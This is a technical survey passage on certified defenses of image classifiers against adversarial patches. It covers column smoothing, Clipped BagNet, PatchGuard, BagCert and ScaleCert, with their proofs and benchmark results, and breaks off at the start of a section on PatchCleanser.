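A transformer can skip the hidden parts of an image. Salman and colleagues discard every token whose block of pixels is completely hidden. Each remaining token includes its block's position, so the network still has the location of the visible strip, and its accuracy hardly changes. A convolutional network can't skip hidden parts as easily because it takes a complete grid as input.

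With blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, a 224-by-224 image has 196 tokens. A column 19 pixels wide usually overlaps two of the 14 columns of blocks, which leaves 28 tokens, one seventh of the total. The computation for attention grows with the square of the number of tokens, so it falls to about one forty-ninth. The computation for the other main operations, which is most of the total in practice, grows in proportion to the number of tokens and falls to one seventh.

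On 1,024 ImageNet photographs, smoothing took 149.5 seconds with ResNet-50 and 14.0 seconds with ViT-S. An undefended ResNet-50 took 0.67 seconds.

#### Wider columns and fewer of them

Widening the columns from 19 to 37 pixels raised the clean accuracy of ViT-S by 3.6 percentage points and lowered its certified accuracy by less than one point. The small loss is surprising because a 32-by-32 patch can then affect 68 votes instead of 50, which raises the lead needed for certification from 100 of 224 votes to 136. On ImageNet, the extra information in a wider column apparently makes up for most of the extra exposure. On CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues confirmed the steep loss that Levine and Feizi had found with columns wider than four pixels.

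They also tried using only every fifth or tenth column. With a step of t pixels, a patch touches at most

⌈(m + s − 1) / t⌉

columns, where the brackets mean rounding up. (The formula printed in the paper's appendix leaves out the column width, but the published results fit this one.) For a 32-by-32 patch, 19-pixel columns and a step of 10, five of 23 votes are exposed, almost the same share as 50 of 224. Rounding makes some patches as harmful as larger ones. A 23-by-23 patch also exposes five votes, and ViT-S certified 30.3% of images against both sizes.

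The formula is exact only if the step divides the image's width. A step of 10 doesn't divide 224, so if the columns start at the left edge and wrap around at the right, a 32-by-32 patch near the left edge can touch six of them. The certified accuracies for steps of 5 and 10 may therefore be slightly too high.

A step of 10 makes the defense about ten times faster. Smoothed ViT-S then takes about twice as long as an undefended ResNet-50 and three to four times as long as an undefended ViT-S. With ResNet-50 as the base classifier, smoothing with every column was more than 200 times slower than the undefended network.

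The same savings make block smoothing practical on ImageNet, which matters for flat patches. A patch 128 pixels wide and 8 high has the same area as a 32-by-32 patch, but it overlaps 146 of the 224 columns when each is 19 pixels wide, so column smoothing can't certify any image against it. With 75-by-75 blocks, the same patch affects about a third of the votes, and a certificate is still possible. But against square patches, blocks certified up to five percentage points fewer images than columns with ViT-B, even after a search over block sizes and steps.

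Even with better base classifiers, Salman and colleagues note, accuracy may suffer when the evidence for the correct class lies in a small part of the image. If a photograph shows a bird in one corner and sky elsewhere, most columns contain no bird, and the votes from the few that do may not outweigh the rest.

### Certificates for pictures that may already contain a patch

Researchers usually certify clean test images, but a camera in use may deliver an image that somebody has already attacked. The vote can certify that image too, because the proof works in either direction between a clean image and a version that differs by one patch. If the top label leads by enough votes on the camera's image, the clean scene would have received the same label. The defender doesn't need to know the correct label or whether there is a patch, provided there is at most one. The certificate guarantees that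 a patch didn't change the label, but the classifier may still have mislabeled the scene by an ordinary mistake.

This is an advantage over defenses such as PatchCleanser, which mask parts of the image before passing it to an ordinary classifier. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a patch added to a certified image fools the underlying classifier, the usual certificate of a masking defense always fails on the attacked image. The defense may still recover the correct label, but it can't confirm that the label is correct.

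For an image to remain certifiable after an attack, it needs a larger lead. A patch that can change e votes can reduce the lead by 2e, and the attacked image still needs a lead of 2e to pass the test, so the clean image must start with a lead of about 4e. For 5-by-5 patches and four-pixel columns on CIFAR-10, that is a lead of 32 votes, which requires all 32 columns to agree.

Zhou and colleagues measured the effect on ImageNet with VOT, a recent defense that also uses votes. Against 16-by-16-pixel patches, VOT certified 50.9% of clean images, and 30.5% would keep their certificate under any attack. With 32-by-32 patches, the figures were 41.2% and 12.1%. VOT's clean accuracy was 71.4%, about ten percentage points below that of the masking defense in the same test.

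## Clipped BagNet, a limit on what each image region can contribute

Column smoothing labels each strip of an image separately, so the network has to run dozens or hundreds of times per image. BagNet scores hundreds of small regions in a single run. A small patch overlaps only some of those regions, but it can make their scores so extreme that they outweigh all the others. Clipped BagNet, introduced in 2020 by Zhanyuan Zhang, Benson Yuan, Michael McCoyd and David Wagner, limits every region's scores so that a defender can calculate the most damage a patch could do.

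### How BagNet works

Brendel and Bethge built BagNet from ResNet-50 by replacing most of its 3-by-3 kernels with 1-by-1 kernels. A 1-by-1 kernel combines only the numbers at a single location, so it doesn't widen the receptive field. The more 3-by-3 kernels remain, the wider the receptive field. The three versions, BagNet-9, BagNet-17 and BagNet-33, are named for the width of their receptive fields in pixels.

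The network computes a 2,048-number feature vector for each region and averages the resulting local logits, ignoring where the regions are. Brendel and Bethge point out that a picture of five unconnected wheels would give such a network more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a real bicycle.

BagNet is still fairly accurate. On ImageNet, the correct class was among the five highest-scoring classes for about 80.5% of images with BagNet-17, which matches AlexNet, and for 87.6% with BagNet-33. Maps of the local logits show which details the network relies on. For example, it often recognizes a tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because people tend to hold the fish up for the camera.

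A small receptive field limits how many local logits a patch can alter, but it doesn't limit how much each of those logits can change. In the earlier example of a network with 49 locations, an attacker who controlled only one location could still change the label.

Xiang and colleagues tried to certify BagNet-17 on ImageNette with negative local logits set to zero but no upper limit. Clean accuracy was 95.5%, but certified accuracy against a 2% patch was zero, because without a known upper limit on the logits, the proof has to allow for any value. An attacker still might not be able to change every label, since pixel values are limited and the network may never produce a large enough logit.

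### The clipping function

Clipped BagNet passes every local logit u through the function

t(u) = tanh(0.05u − 1)

and adds up the results for each class. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve whose values always lie between −1 and 1. Some sample values are:

| Local logit u | −20 | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped value t(u) | −0.96 | −0.76 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

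Raising a logit from 0 to 40 adds about 1.5 to the clipped value, but raising it from 60 to 400 adds less than 0.04.

In the example with 49 locations, the correct class's score of 10 becomes −0.46 and the wrong class's score of 2 becomes −0.72. The correct class leads by about 0.25 at each location, or 12.2 over the 48 that the attacker doesn't control. The remaining location can reduce this lead by at most 2, so the correct class wins however large the attacker makes the wrong class's logit there.

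Clipping can't stop the attack if the patch affects too many locations. In the earlier version of the example, a patch raised the wrong class's score to 40 at 12 of the 49 locations. After clipping, the wrong class's total of −17.4 is still higher than the correct class's −22.6, so the attack succeeds.

Brendel and Bethge had already found that the exact size of the local logits matters little to the network's accuracy, which suggested that limiting them would not ruin it. They replaced every local logit in BagNet-33 with 1 if it was above a threshold and 0 otherwise. With some thresholds, the share of images with the correct class in the network's top five predictions stayed within 3 to 4 percentage points of normal.

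### The certificate

Let k be the largest number of local features whose receptive fields a patch can overlap. For any patch position, the proof that a wrong class cannot overtake the correct one goes as follows:

1. The features outside the patch's reach keep their values. Let δ be the correct class's lead over the wrong class, added up over these features only.
2. At each exposed feature, the correct class's clipped value is above −1 and the wrong class's is below 1, whatever the attacker paints. The correct class can therefore be behind by at most 2 there.
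3. All k exposed features together can put the correct class behind by at most 2k.
4. If δ is greater than 2k, the correct class still has the higher total.

The label is safe if this holds against every wrong class at every patch position.

The exposed features can contribute at most 2k against the correct class, but the patch could reduce that class's total lead across the image by almost 4k if those features strongly favored it before the attack. This is why δ leaves the exposed features out.

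Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models*, describe the test as a comparison of bounds. At every patch position, the correct class's lowest possible total must be above the highest possible total of any other class. They contrast this with Levine and Feizi's simpler test for smoothing, which uses only the lead over the whole image.

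To find k, Xiang and colleagues calculate the width of the square window of features that a patch can affect:

w = ⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

Here p is the patch's width, r is the width of the receptive field, and s is the distance between neighboring receptive fields, which is 8 pixels in BagNet. On a 224-by-224 image, BagNet-17 has 26 × 26 = 676 local features. A 32-by-32 patch gives w = (32 + 17 − 1) / 8 = 6, so it can affect at most 6 × 6 = 36 features. The lead among the other 640 features must be greater than 72.

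A 6-by-6 window fits into the grid of features in 21 × 21 = 441 places, and these cover all 37,249 positions of the patch. The network runs only once, and the rest of the work is adding and comparing clipped values.

A lead of 72 over 640 features averages only 0.11 per feature, but in many photographs the evidence is concentrated in one part of the image. Suppose some strong regions have a logit of 60 for the correct class and 0 for its closest rival, which gives a lead of about 1.73 per region after clipping, and the two classes tie everywhere else. To reach a lead of 72, at least 42 strong regions must lie outside the patch's window. If the attacker can place the patch where it affects 36 other strong regions, the image needs at least 78 of them to be certified.

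#### Top-five guarantees and several patches

The same calculation can prove that the correct class stays among the five highest-scoring ones if, at every patch position, fewer than five wrong classes could reach its score. Zhou and colleagues criticize this method for treating each wrong class as if it could receive all the votes the attacker controls, when the attacker would have to divide them among the classes. The objection is sound for defenses based on votes but doesn't carry over directly to Clipped BagNet. Because Clipped BagNet clips each class's logit separately, an attacker might raise several wrong classes at the same location.

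The proof also works for several patches, because the exposed features don't have to be next to each other. Two 32-by-32 patches expose up to 72 features of BagNet-17, which doubles the required lead to 144. But there are about 97,000 pairs of windows to check instead of 441 single windows.

In *DetectorGuard*, Xiang and Mittal (2021) chose clipping over masking for an object detector partly because clipping can handle more than one patch. They set negative values to zero so a patch can't cancel evidence for an object elsewhere in the picture. In a trial on 50 photographs with 32-by-32 patches close to the object, the defense certified 22.4% of objects against one patch and 18.0% against two. These figures may be too high because the trial covered only a sixteenth of the possible combinations of patch positions.

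### Results on ImageNette and CIFAR-10

Xiang and colleagues compared Clipped BagNet with column smoothing while testing their own defense, PatchGuard. Clipped BagNet's clean accuracies in that comparison are just below those of an unclipped BagNet-17, so they probably used BagNet-17. The window sizes and leads below assume they did.

| Images | Patch | Window exposed | Lead needed | Clipped BagNet, certified | Column smoothing, certified |
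|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette | 1% | 5 × 5 | 50 | 74.6% | 82.3% |
| ImageNette | 2% | 6 × 6 | 72 | 60.9% | 79.1% |
| ImageNette | 3% | 7 × 7 | 98 | 45.9% | 75.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.4% (2 × 2) | 4 × 4 | 32 | 44.2% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.4% (5 × 5) | 6 × 6 | 72 | 9.3% | 56.2% |

Clean accuracy was 94.9% on ImageNette and 84.2% on CIFAR-10, slightly better than column smoothing's 92.1% and 83.9%. It doesn't depend on the patch size, which Clipped BagNet uses only for the certificate. (Salman and colleagues list the 9.3% under 4-by-4 patches, but a patch covering 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 image is 5 by 5.)

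The certificates covered 79% of the correctly labeled ImageNette images for the smallest patch but only 48% for the largest. On CIFAR-10, the share fell from 52% to 11%. Even interval bounds did better against 5-by-5 patches on CIFAR-10, certifying 30.3%.

Xiang and colleagues took their Clipped BagNet settings from the original paper, but their version may have been weaker. They measured a clean accuracy of 49.5% on ImageNet, whereas the original paper reported 62.0%, according to Zhou and colleagues.

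The CIFAR-10 certificates strictly apply only to patches added after the images were enlarged. Xiang and colleagues found that BagNet did badly on such small images, so they enlarged them to 192 by 192 pixels and scaled the patch in proportion, which makes a 5-by-5 patch 30 pixels wide. But they used bicubic interpolation, which calculates each new pixel from a 4-by-4 block of original ones, so a patch on the original image affects pixels outside the 30-by-30 area.

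### Why certified accuracy falls so fast

On ImageNette, increasing the patch size from 1% to 3% of the image lowers certified accuracy by 28.7 percentage points for Clipped BagNet, but by only 6.6 points for column smoothing with 25-pixel columns. Clipped BagNet loses more accuracy even though the patch can affect a much smaller share of its network's output. That share rises from 3.7% to 7.2% of BagNet-17's features, compared with a rise from about 18% to 25% of the votes in column smoothing.

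One reason is that an exposed feature can hurt the correct class much more than an unexposed feature helps it. In the example with 49 locations, each unexposed location adds 0.25 to the correct class's lead, while an exposed one can subtract 2, so it takes eight unexposed locations to offset one exposed location.

Losing the exposed features would do little damage by itself. Xiang and colleagues removed every possible 6-by-6 window of features, one at a time, from an unclipped BagNet-17. For 92.7% of ImageNette images, the model predicted the correct label whichever window they removed. Clipped BagNet certifies only 60.9% against a patch that exposes a window of this size, so most of the difference must come from the false evidence an attacker could add. PatchGuard removes much of that evidence by masking suspicious features instead of clipping them.

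#### Worst-case counting

The proof assumes the attacker has full control of every exposed feature, but most of these features also cover part of the original image. When a 32-by-32 patch exposes 36 features of BagNet-17, only four have receptive fields entirely inside the patch. Depending on the patch's position, a feature at the corner of the window may have just one of its 289 pixels in the patch. The proof still assumes that changing this one pixel can push the feature completely in favor of the wrong class.

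Metzen and Yatsura saw the difference when they attacked a similar network they had built for their own defense, BagCert. Their patches usually reversed the scores in the middle of the window, but scores near its edge were much harder to reverse. Many images that Clipped BagNet fails to certify are therefore probably safe.

#### Ordinary training

BagNet is trained to give the correct class a high probability on clean images, not to keep that class well ahead after clipping when part of the image is attacked. Metzen and Yatsura criticize Clipped BagNet because it adds its protection after training and uses constants that need careful tuning.

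Xiang and colleagues measured how much training can affect the certified accuracy of PatchGuard with BagNet-17. They continued training the network while hiding the window with the most evidence for the correct class, so that it learned to use evidence from elsewhere in the image. Certified accuracy rose from 83.8% to 86.7% against 2% patches on ImageNette, and from 31.7% to 47.3% against 2.4% patches on CIFAR-10.

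Even without the extra training, PatchGuard certified over 20 percentage points more images than Clipped BagNet on both datasets. Ordinary training therefore explains only part of Clipped BagNet's weakness. It explains more of that weakness on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNette.

#### Evidence lost to clipping

Clipping lowers clean accuracy by only about one percentage point on each dataset. It can also shrink the correct class's lead over the other classes without changing the predicted label. This doesn't affect clean accuracy, but it matters for certification, which requires a large lead.

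Xiang and colleagues showed how much different networks depend on large local logits by cutting them off at fixed limits, a simpler form of clipping than tanh. The clean accuracies were:

| Network | Images | No limits | 0 to 50 | 0 to 15 | 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNette | 99.6% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| BagNet-33 | ImageNette | 97.2% | 97.0% | 95.8% | 94.1% |
| BagNet-17 | ImageNette | 95.9% | 94.7% | 92.3% | 87.9% |
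| BagNet-9 | ImageNette | 92.5% | 91.4% | 85.4% | 73.8% |
| BagNet-17 | CIFAR-10 | 85.4% | 83.2% | 73.3% | 64.5% |

Xiang and colleagues explain that networks with small receptive fields recognize the correct class in only a few regions. Those regions need large logits to outweigh the rest, but clipping reduces these large logits.

The problem is worst on CIFAR-10. After the sixfold enlargement, a region 17 pixels wide covers an area less than three pixels wide in the original image, which is too small for even a person to recognize anything. This probably explains much of why Clipped BagNet certifies 9.3% of images against a 5-by-5 patch on CIFAR-10 but 60.9% against a 2% patch on ImageNette, even though both patches expose 36 features.

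A wider receptive field would make the network more accurate and less sensitive to clipping, but it would also let a patch affect more features. A 32-by-32 patch can affect 64 of BagNet-33's 576 features, which raises the required lead from 72 to 128. With BagNet-9, it can affect only 25 of 729, but the network is less accurate even before clipping. Xiang and colleagues later concluded in PatchCleanser that relying on particular architectures, such as those with small receptive fields, had greatly limited earlier certified defenses.

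## PatchGuard and BagCert, which use where the corrupted features lie

A small patch can corrupt only features that lie next to each other. The test that Levine and Feizi use for smoothing ignores this, since it assumes that every vote the patch can change currently goes to the correct class. Xiang and colleagues show what this misses with a row of 11 votes:

C C W C C W C C W C C

Each C is a vote for the correct class, each W is a vote for the same wrong class, and the patch can change any three neighboring votes. The correct class leads 8 to 3. This lead of 5 fails the test, which requires a lead of 6, twice the number of votes the patch can change. But any three neighboring votes include one that is already wrong, so the patch can take only two votes from the correct class. The worst possible result is 6 to 5, so the patch cannot change the label.

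PatchGuard, by Xiang and colleagues, uses the positions of features when it labels an image, finding the most suspicious window of features and removing it. BagCert keeps all its votes and uses their positions only in the certificate. Clipped BagNet's certificate also checks each patch position separately, but the defense keeps whatever false evidence the patch adds.

### Robust masking

PatchGuard works with any network that has small receptive fields, such as BagNet-17. It turns the local logits into a label by a procedure that Xiang and colleagues call robust masking:

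1. Replace every negative local logit with zero.
2. For each class, slide a window over the grid of features and find the position where that class's logits have the highest total.
3. Remove the logits in that window from the class's score.
4. Add up each class's remaining logits and choose the class with the highest total.

Every class loses its own strongest window, so the defender doesn't need to know which class the attacker is promoting.

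The window has to cover every feature the patch can reach, so its width is the one used to certify Clipped BagNet:

w = ⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

Here p is the largest patch width the defender expects, and r and s are the width and spacing of the receptive fields. A patch that never touches more than n receptive fields in a row can be at most ns − r + 1 pixels wide, and solving for n gives w. For BagNet-17, where r is 17 and s is 8, a window six features wide covers patches up to 32 pixels wide, and a 33-pixel patch requires a window seven features wide.

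If a patch produces strong evidence for a wrong class, its window stands out and the defense masks it. Evidence weak enough to avoid masking does little to change the label.

The first step sets negative logits to zero because an attacker could otherwise give the correct class a hugely negative logit. Masking would leave that logit in place, since it removes only the window with the highest total. Setting negative logits to zero hardly lowers BagNet-17's clean accuracy.

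### The proof

The main step in the proof, Lemma 1, limits the score an attacker can give a wrong class. Let t be that class's evidence (the sum of its logits after the first step) outside the patch's window, and let e be the evidence the attacker creates inside it. If the defense removes a window containing evidence e′, the class's final score is

S = t + e − e′

The lemma also allows for an optional threshold T, between 0 and 1. With a threshold, the defense removes a class's strongest window only if it holds more than a share T of that class's total evidence. The lemma states that S is at most t / (1 − T), and there are four cases:

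1. The defense removes exactly the patch's window. Then e′ equals e, and S = t.
2. The defense removes a window that doesn't overlap the patch's. That window must hold at least as much evidence, or the defense would have chosen the patch's window instead. So e is at most e′, and S is at most t.
3. The defense removes a window that partly overlaps the patch's. The overlap counts equally toward both windows' totals, so the genuine evidence removed is at least as large as the false evidence left behind. Again S is at most t.
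4. The defense removes nothing, because no window holds more than a share T of the evidence. Then e is at most T(t + e), which means that e is at most tT / (1 − T). Adding t gives the limit of t / (1 − T).

The proof needs a lower limit on the correct class's evidence. At worst, the attacker reduces that evidence to zero inside the patch's window. The defense then removes the strongest window from what is left, so the correct class keeps only its evidence outside both windows. PatchGuard certifies the image if this remainder is higher than every wrong class's upper limit at every possible position of the patch's window.

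In the earlier example, a patch fooled a network with 49 locations by raising a wrong class's score from 2 to 40 at 12 of them, and Clipped BagNet's clipping didn't prevent it. Suppose those 12 locations form a 3-by-4 window and T is zero. The wrong class can now score at most 37 × 2 = 74, however large the attacker makes that class's logits. The correct class, which scores 10 at each location, keeps at least 25 × 10 = 250, so the attacker can't change the label.

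PatchGuard can't certify an image whose useful evidence all lies in one small area, because the correct class can lose two windows of evidence. But the correct class doesn't have to outweigh false evidence, which is an advantage. Suppose some regions of an image have a logit of 60 for the correct class, all other logits are zero, and no window contains more than five of these strong regions. PatchGuard needs 11 strong regions to certify the image, because the patch and the mask can each remove five. With BagNet-17 and a 32-by-32 patch, Clipped BagNet needs 47, because the patch may cover five and the other 42 must outweigh the false evidence the patch adds.

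Xiang and colleagues set T to zero by default, so the defense masks clean images too, which lowers clean accuracy only slightly. On ImageNette, with patches covering 2% of the image, raising T from 0 to 0.6 improved clean accuracy from 95.0% to 95.5% but cut certified accuracy from 86.7% to 38.7%. The same change raises the limit on a wrong class's score from t to 2.5t.

Setting T to 1 turns masking off. PatchGuard then becomes Clipped BagNet if it uses that defense's clipping function, or derandomized smoothing if the features are votes from image strips. Lemma 1 gives no limit because 1 − T is zero, so both defenses rely on the limits they place on each clipped value or vote.

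### What masking gains

Xiang and colleagues tested robust masking with BagNet-17 and with column smoothing. The certified accuracies were:

| Images | Patch | Clipped BagNet | PatchGuard, BagNet-17 | Column smoothing | PatchGuard, column smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette | 1% | 74.6% | 89.0% | 82.3% | 83.1% |
| ImageNette | 2% | 60.9% | 86.7% | 79.1% | 79.9% |
| ImageNette | 3% | 45.9% | 83.0% | 75.7% | 76.8% |
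| CIFAR-10 | 0.4% | 44.2% | 63.8% | 68.9% | 69.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.4% | 9.3% | 47.3% | 56.2% | 57.7% |

On ImageNette, PatchGuard with BagNet-17 had a clean accuracy of about 95% and certified more than 90% of its correct predictions against patches covering 2% of the image.

PatchGuard certified 14 to 38 percentage points more images than Clipped BagNet but at most 1.5 points more than column smoothing. The small gain over column smoothing makes sense because each column can add only one vote to a wrong class, which leaves little false evidence to remove. PatchGuard's BagNet also had extra training with part of its evidence hidden. Column smoothing can't easily use this training because its base classifier receives only a few of the columns at each training step.

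Masking adds little computing time. PatchGuard with BagNet-17 took 16.6 milliseconds per ImageNet photograph, compared with 12.1 for BagNet-17 alone. PatchGuard with column smoothing took 404.4 milliseconds.

The best receptive field depends on the images:

| Network | ImageNette, clean | ImageNette, certified (2% patch) | CIFAR-10, certified (2.4% patch) | CIFAR-10, certified (6.2% patch) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
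| BagNet-33 | 96.3% | 86.0% | 42.7% | 20.6% |
| BagNet-17 | 95.0% | 86.7% | 47.3% | 26.8% |
| BagNet-9 | 91.8% | 82.8% | 51.7% | 37.5% |

On ImageNette, BagNet-33 was more accurate than BagNet-17 on clean images, but a patch can corrupt more of its features, so the two certified nearly the same share of images. On CIFAR-10, the network with the smallest receptive field certified the most images, and its advantage grew with patch size. Its clean accuracy was about 75%, compared with about 88% for BagNet-33.

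PatchGuard can also certify images against much larger patches. Against a patch of 96 by 96 pixels, or 18% of the image, it certified 50.7% of ImageNette images and had a clean accuracy of 91.1%. A patch that size can hide the whole object in some photographs, and no defense can then recover the label.

### The mask must be at least as large as the patch

A defender using PatchGuard has to choose the mask size in advance, and Salman and colleagues object that the resulting model certifies nothing against patches larger than its mask. On CIFAR-10, the model built for 2-by-2 patches certified 69.2% of images against those patches and none against the larger size in their comparison. A single column-smoothing network certified 68.9% against the 2-by-2 patches and 56.2% against the larger size.

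The objection is correct for PatchGuard with BagNet. A patch that is too large leaves some exposed features outside the mask, and because PatchGuard doesn't cap their logits, the proof has to allow for any value. The objection is weaker for PatchGuard with column smoothing, the version used for these CIFAR-10 figures, because each column can add at most 1 to a class's score. With columns four pixels wide, a 5-by-5 patch exposes eight columns, and a mask for 2-by-2 patches covers five, so the attacker could add at most 3 to a wrong class's score after masking. The published proof doesn't use this limit, but one that did could still certify some images.

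A defender who is unsure of the patch size can choose a larger mask. Xiang and colleagues measured what this costs on ImageNette with BagNet-17:

| Mask built for | Clean accuracy | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% patches | 95.2% | 89.0% | none | none |
| 2% patches | 95.0% | 88.2% | 86.7% | none |
| 3% patches | 94.8% | 87.1% | 85.3% | 83.0% |
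| 4.5% patches | 94.6% | 86.0% | 84.1% | 81.8% |

Even the largest mask reduced certified accuracy against 1% patches by only three percentage points. The reduction was larger on CIFAR-10, where certified accuracy against 2.4% patches was 41.7% with a mask built for 6.2% patches and 47.3% with one built for 2.4% patches.

These figures depend on a tighter proof for patches smaller than the mask. A mask that covers the whole patch window also removes some of the wrong class's genuine evidence around that window, which lowers the upper bound on that class's score. Without this refinement, a mask sized for 3% patches would certify only 83.0% of images against 1% patches, instead of 87.1%. Salman and colleagues didn't use the refinement, so their comparison somewhat understates what a PatchGuard model can certify against patches smaller than its mask.

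A larger mask reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. PatchGuard's mask also depends on the expected patch size, so a defender who later expects larger patches has to change the mask, which may change the labels the classifier assigns to clean images. With smoothing, expecting larger patches changes only the certificate and leaves those labels the same.

The mask's shape matters too. Xiang and colleagues tested nine rectangular patches, each covering between 4.2% and 4.6% of the image, from 16 by 144 pixels to 144 by 16. Certified accuracy on ImageNette stayed between 78.0% and 80.7%, but each test used a mask made for that patch's shape. A defender who doesn't know the shape would need a mask large enough for all of them.

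To handle several patches, Xiang and colleagues suggest removing each class's highest logits, wherever they are, instead of the logits in one window. The limit on wrong classes' scores still holds, but the correct class loses its highest logits from across the image, so the defense certifies fewer images.

### BagCert's votes and its two conditions

BagCert, which Metzen and Yatsura introduced in 2021, needs no mask. Its network resembles BagNet and uses mostly 1-by-1 kernels. On CIFAR-10, it has one region centered on each pixel, or 1,024 in all. The network scores every class for each region, and the last step changes each score to 1 if it is zero or higher and to 0 if it is negative. A region can therefore vote for several classes or for none. The class with the most votes becomes the label.

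With receptive fields 7 pixels wide, a 5-by-5 patch can affect an 11-by-11 block of regions, or 121 votes for each class. At each region, let Δ be the correct class's vote minus a wrong class's vote, which is 1, 0 or −1. Let R be the number of regions the patch can affect. Metzen and Yatsura give two conditions under which the wrong class can't win:

- Condition 3.3: the sum of Δ over all regions is greater than 2R.
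- Condition 3.2: for every patch position, the sum of Δ over the regions outside the patch's reach is greater than R.

At worst, an attacker makes Δ equal to −1 at every exposed region, which leaves the correct class behind by R votes across those regions. Condition 3.2 requires the other regions to make up this deficit. Condition 3.3, which is essentially Levine and Feizi's test, also assumes that the correct class was ahead at every exposed region before the attack, so any image that passes it also passes Condition 3.2.

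Metzen and Yatsura illustrate the difference with a small example in which the patch can affect three regions. The correct class leads by 5 votes, so Condition 3.3 fails because it requires a lead of more than 6. But the three exposed regions contribute only 1 to this lead, and the others contribute 4. Even if the patch turns all three exposed votes against the correct class, it still leads by 4 − 3 = 1, so Condition 3.2 holds.

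Condition 3.2 also has the same form as Clipped BagNet's test. Its required lead is R instead of 2k because its values lie between 0 and 1 rather than −1 and 1.

Checking every patch position is fast because the network runs only once and each check takes only a few additions. After the network runs, the computer builds a summed-area table, in which each entry is the sum of all values above and to the left of it. Four entries are enough to calculate the sum over any rectangle. On CIFAR-10, Condition 3.2 certified about three percentage points more images than Condition 3.3 with the same network and took no noticeable extra time. Condition 3.3 is useful when the affected regions don't form rectangles and there are too many patch positions to check.

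### Training for the certificate

Metzen and Yatsura train BagCert's network to increase the lead that the certificate requires. If the correct class leads its closest rival by d votes, Condition 3.3 holds for any patch that exposes fewer than d/2 regions. A larger lead therefore gives protection against larger patches. Since the defender may not know the patch size in advance, the training treats every number of exposed regions up to some maximum as equally likely. This leads to the loss

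L = − min( d / n , M )

where n is the number of regions and M is the margin, the point beyond which a larger lead earns no further reward. On CIFAR-10, M = 0.5 corresponds to a lead of 512 votes. This is about the lead that Condition 3.3 requires when a patch exposes 256 regions, as a 10-by-10 patch does with 7-pixel receptive fields.

Ordinary training is impossible with votes of 0 or 1, because a slight change to the weights usually changes no vote and so doesn't show which way to adjust them. Metzen and Yatsura calculate the loss from the real votes, but calculate the adjustments as if the jump from 0 to 1 were a smooth S-shaped curve. When they used the smooth curve throughout, four of five training runs ended no better than random guessing, while all five runs with 0/1 votes reached high accuracy.

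### BagCert on CIFAR-10

The best BagCert network, with 7-pixel receptive fields and a margin of 0.5, had 86% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. It certified 60% of the images against 5-by-5 patches, or about 70% of those it classified correctly. PatchGuard certified 57.7% with column smoothing and 47.3% with BagNet-17.

BagCert's regions are seven pixels wide on the original images, compared with less than three for PatchGuard's BagNet-17, so the 13-point gap between the two defenses doesn't show how much the training helps.

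With Condition 3.3, BagCert had nearly the same tradeoff between clean and certified accuracy as block smoothing, despite its different network and training. Metzen and Yatsura suspect that both methods achieve close to the best possible results under that condition. If so, most of BagCert's remaining advantage over block smoothing in certified accuracy comes from Condition 3.2.

BagCert is also fast. According to the paper, this network certified all 10,000 test images in 43.2 seconds on one graphics processor. The conference slides by Metzen and Yatsura list 40.6 seconds for 7-pixel receptive fields and 43.2 seconds for 9-pixel ones. At either speed, it is at least 18 times as fast as block smoothing but slower than column smoothing.

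BagCert takes longer than column smoothing, and the main reason to use it anyway is flat patches, which reduce column smoothing's certified accuracy to nearly zero. Metzen and Yatsura tested 24-pixel patches of different shapes, and BagCert certified at least 40% of images against each one. A strip 24 pixels wide and one pixel high is harder to certify against than a 5-by-5 square because it can affect 30 × 7 = 210 regions, compared with 121 for the square. They used the same network for every shape, without retraining. Unlike PatchGuard, BagCert needs the patch's shape and size only to compute the certificate. The same network also certified some images against patches as large as 10 by 10 pixels, almost a tenth of the image.

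BagCert's networks ranked differently under attack than by certified accuracy. Metzen and Yatsura placed each patch where Condition 3.2 showed the smallest remaining lead and then optimized its pixels. Networks with somewhat wider receptive fields did better against these attacks than their certified accuracy would suggest. This is probably because a wider receptive field creates more regions that the patch barely touches. The certificate counts these regions' votes as lost, although the patch probably seldom reverses them. Metzen and Yatsura suggest using interval bounds to calculate which votes a patch could change, which could certify more images but would require more runs of the network.

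### ScaleCert

*ScaleCert* (2021), by Han, Xu and colleagues, looks for the patch's influence in the network's first layers instead of its last, so it can use an ordinary ResNet with large receptive fields. Han and colleagues found that the 200 strongest responses in the first layer formed a single cluster in about 75% of images with a patch, but usually formed three or more in clean images.

The defense keeps only the strongest responses in an early layer, typically 10% to 20% of them, and sets the rest to zero. It then hides one window of the image at a time, but only in areas that feed the remaining responses. If hiding a window changes the label, the defense may raise an alarm.

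The defender certifies a clean image by checking that the classifier labels it correctly whichever of these windows is hidden. If an attacker then adds a patch, at least one window covers it completely, and hiding that window gives the correct label. If the patch changes the label of the whole image, the two labels differ, which triggers the alarm.

This is certified detection, an easier goal than the certified recovery that PatchGuard and BagCert provide, so the accuracies aren't directly comparable. Against 2.4% patches on CIFAR-10, Han and colleagues certified 75.3% of images with 78.9% clean accuracy. On ImageNet they certified 60.4% against 1% patches, and the appendix to *ScaleCert* reports more than 40% against 8% patches. Merging overlapping windows cut the masked copies to as few as 25 per image, which took about 0.2 seconds to process.

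The alarm also indicates where the patch probably is. In a test on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, patches covering 5% of the image reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy to 14.0%, and hiding the suspicious area raised it to 85.8%. No proof guarantees that these recovered labels are correct.

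## PatchCleanser and its successors, which mask pixels in front of any classifier

PatchGuard and BagCert need networks with small receptive fields, which lowers their clean accuracy. PatchCleanser, by Xiang and colleagues, instead masks part of the image before the network processes it. The defense uses only the labels the network gives to the masked copies, so it works with any classifier.

The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so the defense makes many copies of the image and masks a different region in each. This guarantees that at least one copy is free of the patch, but the attacker may control the labels the classifier gives to all the others. The defender therefore also needs a way to recognize the clean copy.

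### How many masks the defense needs

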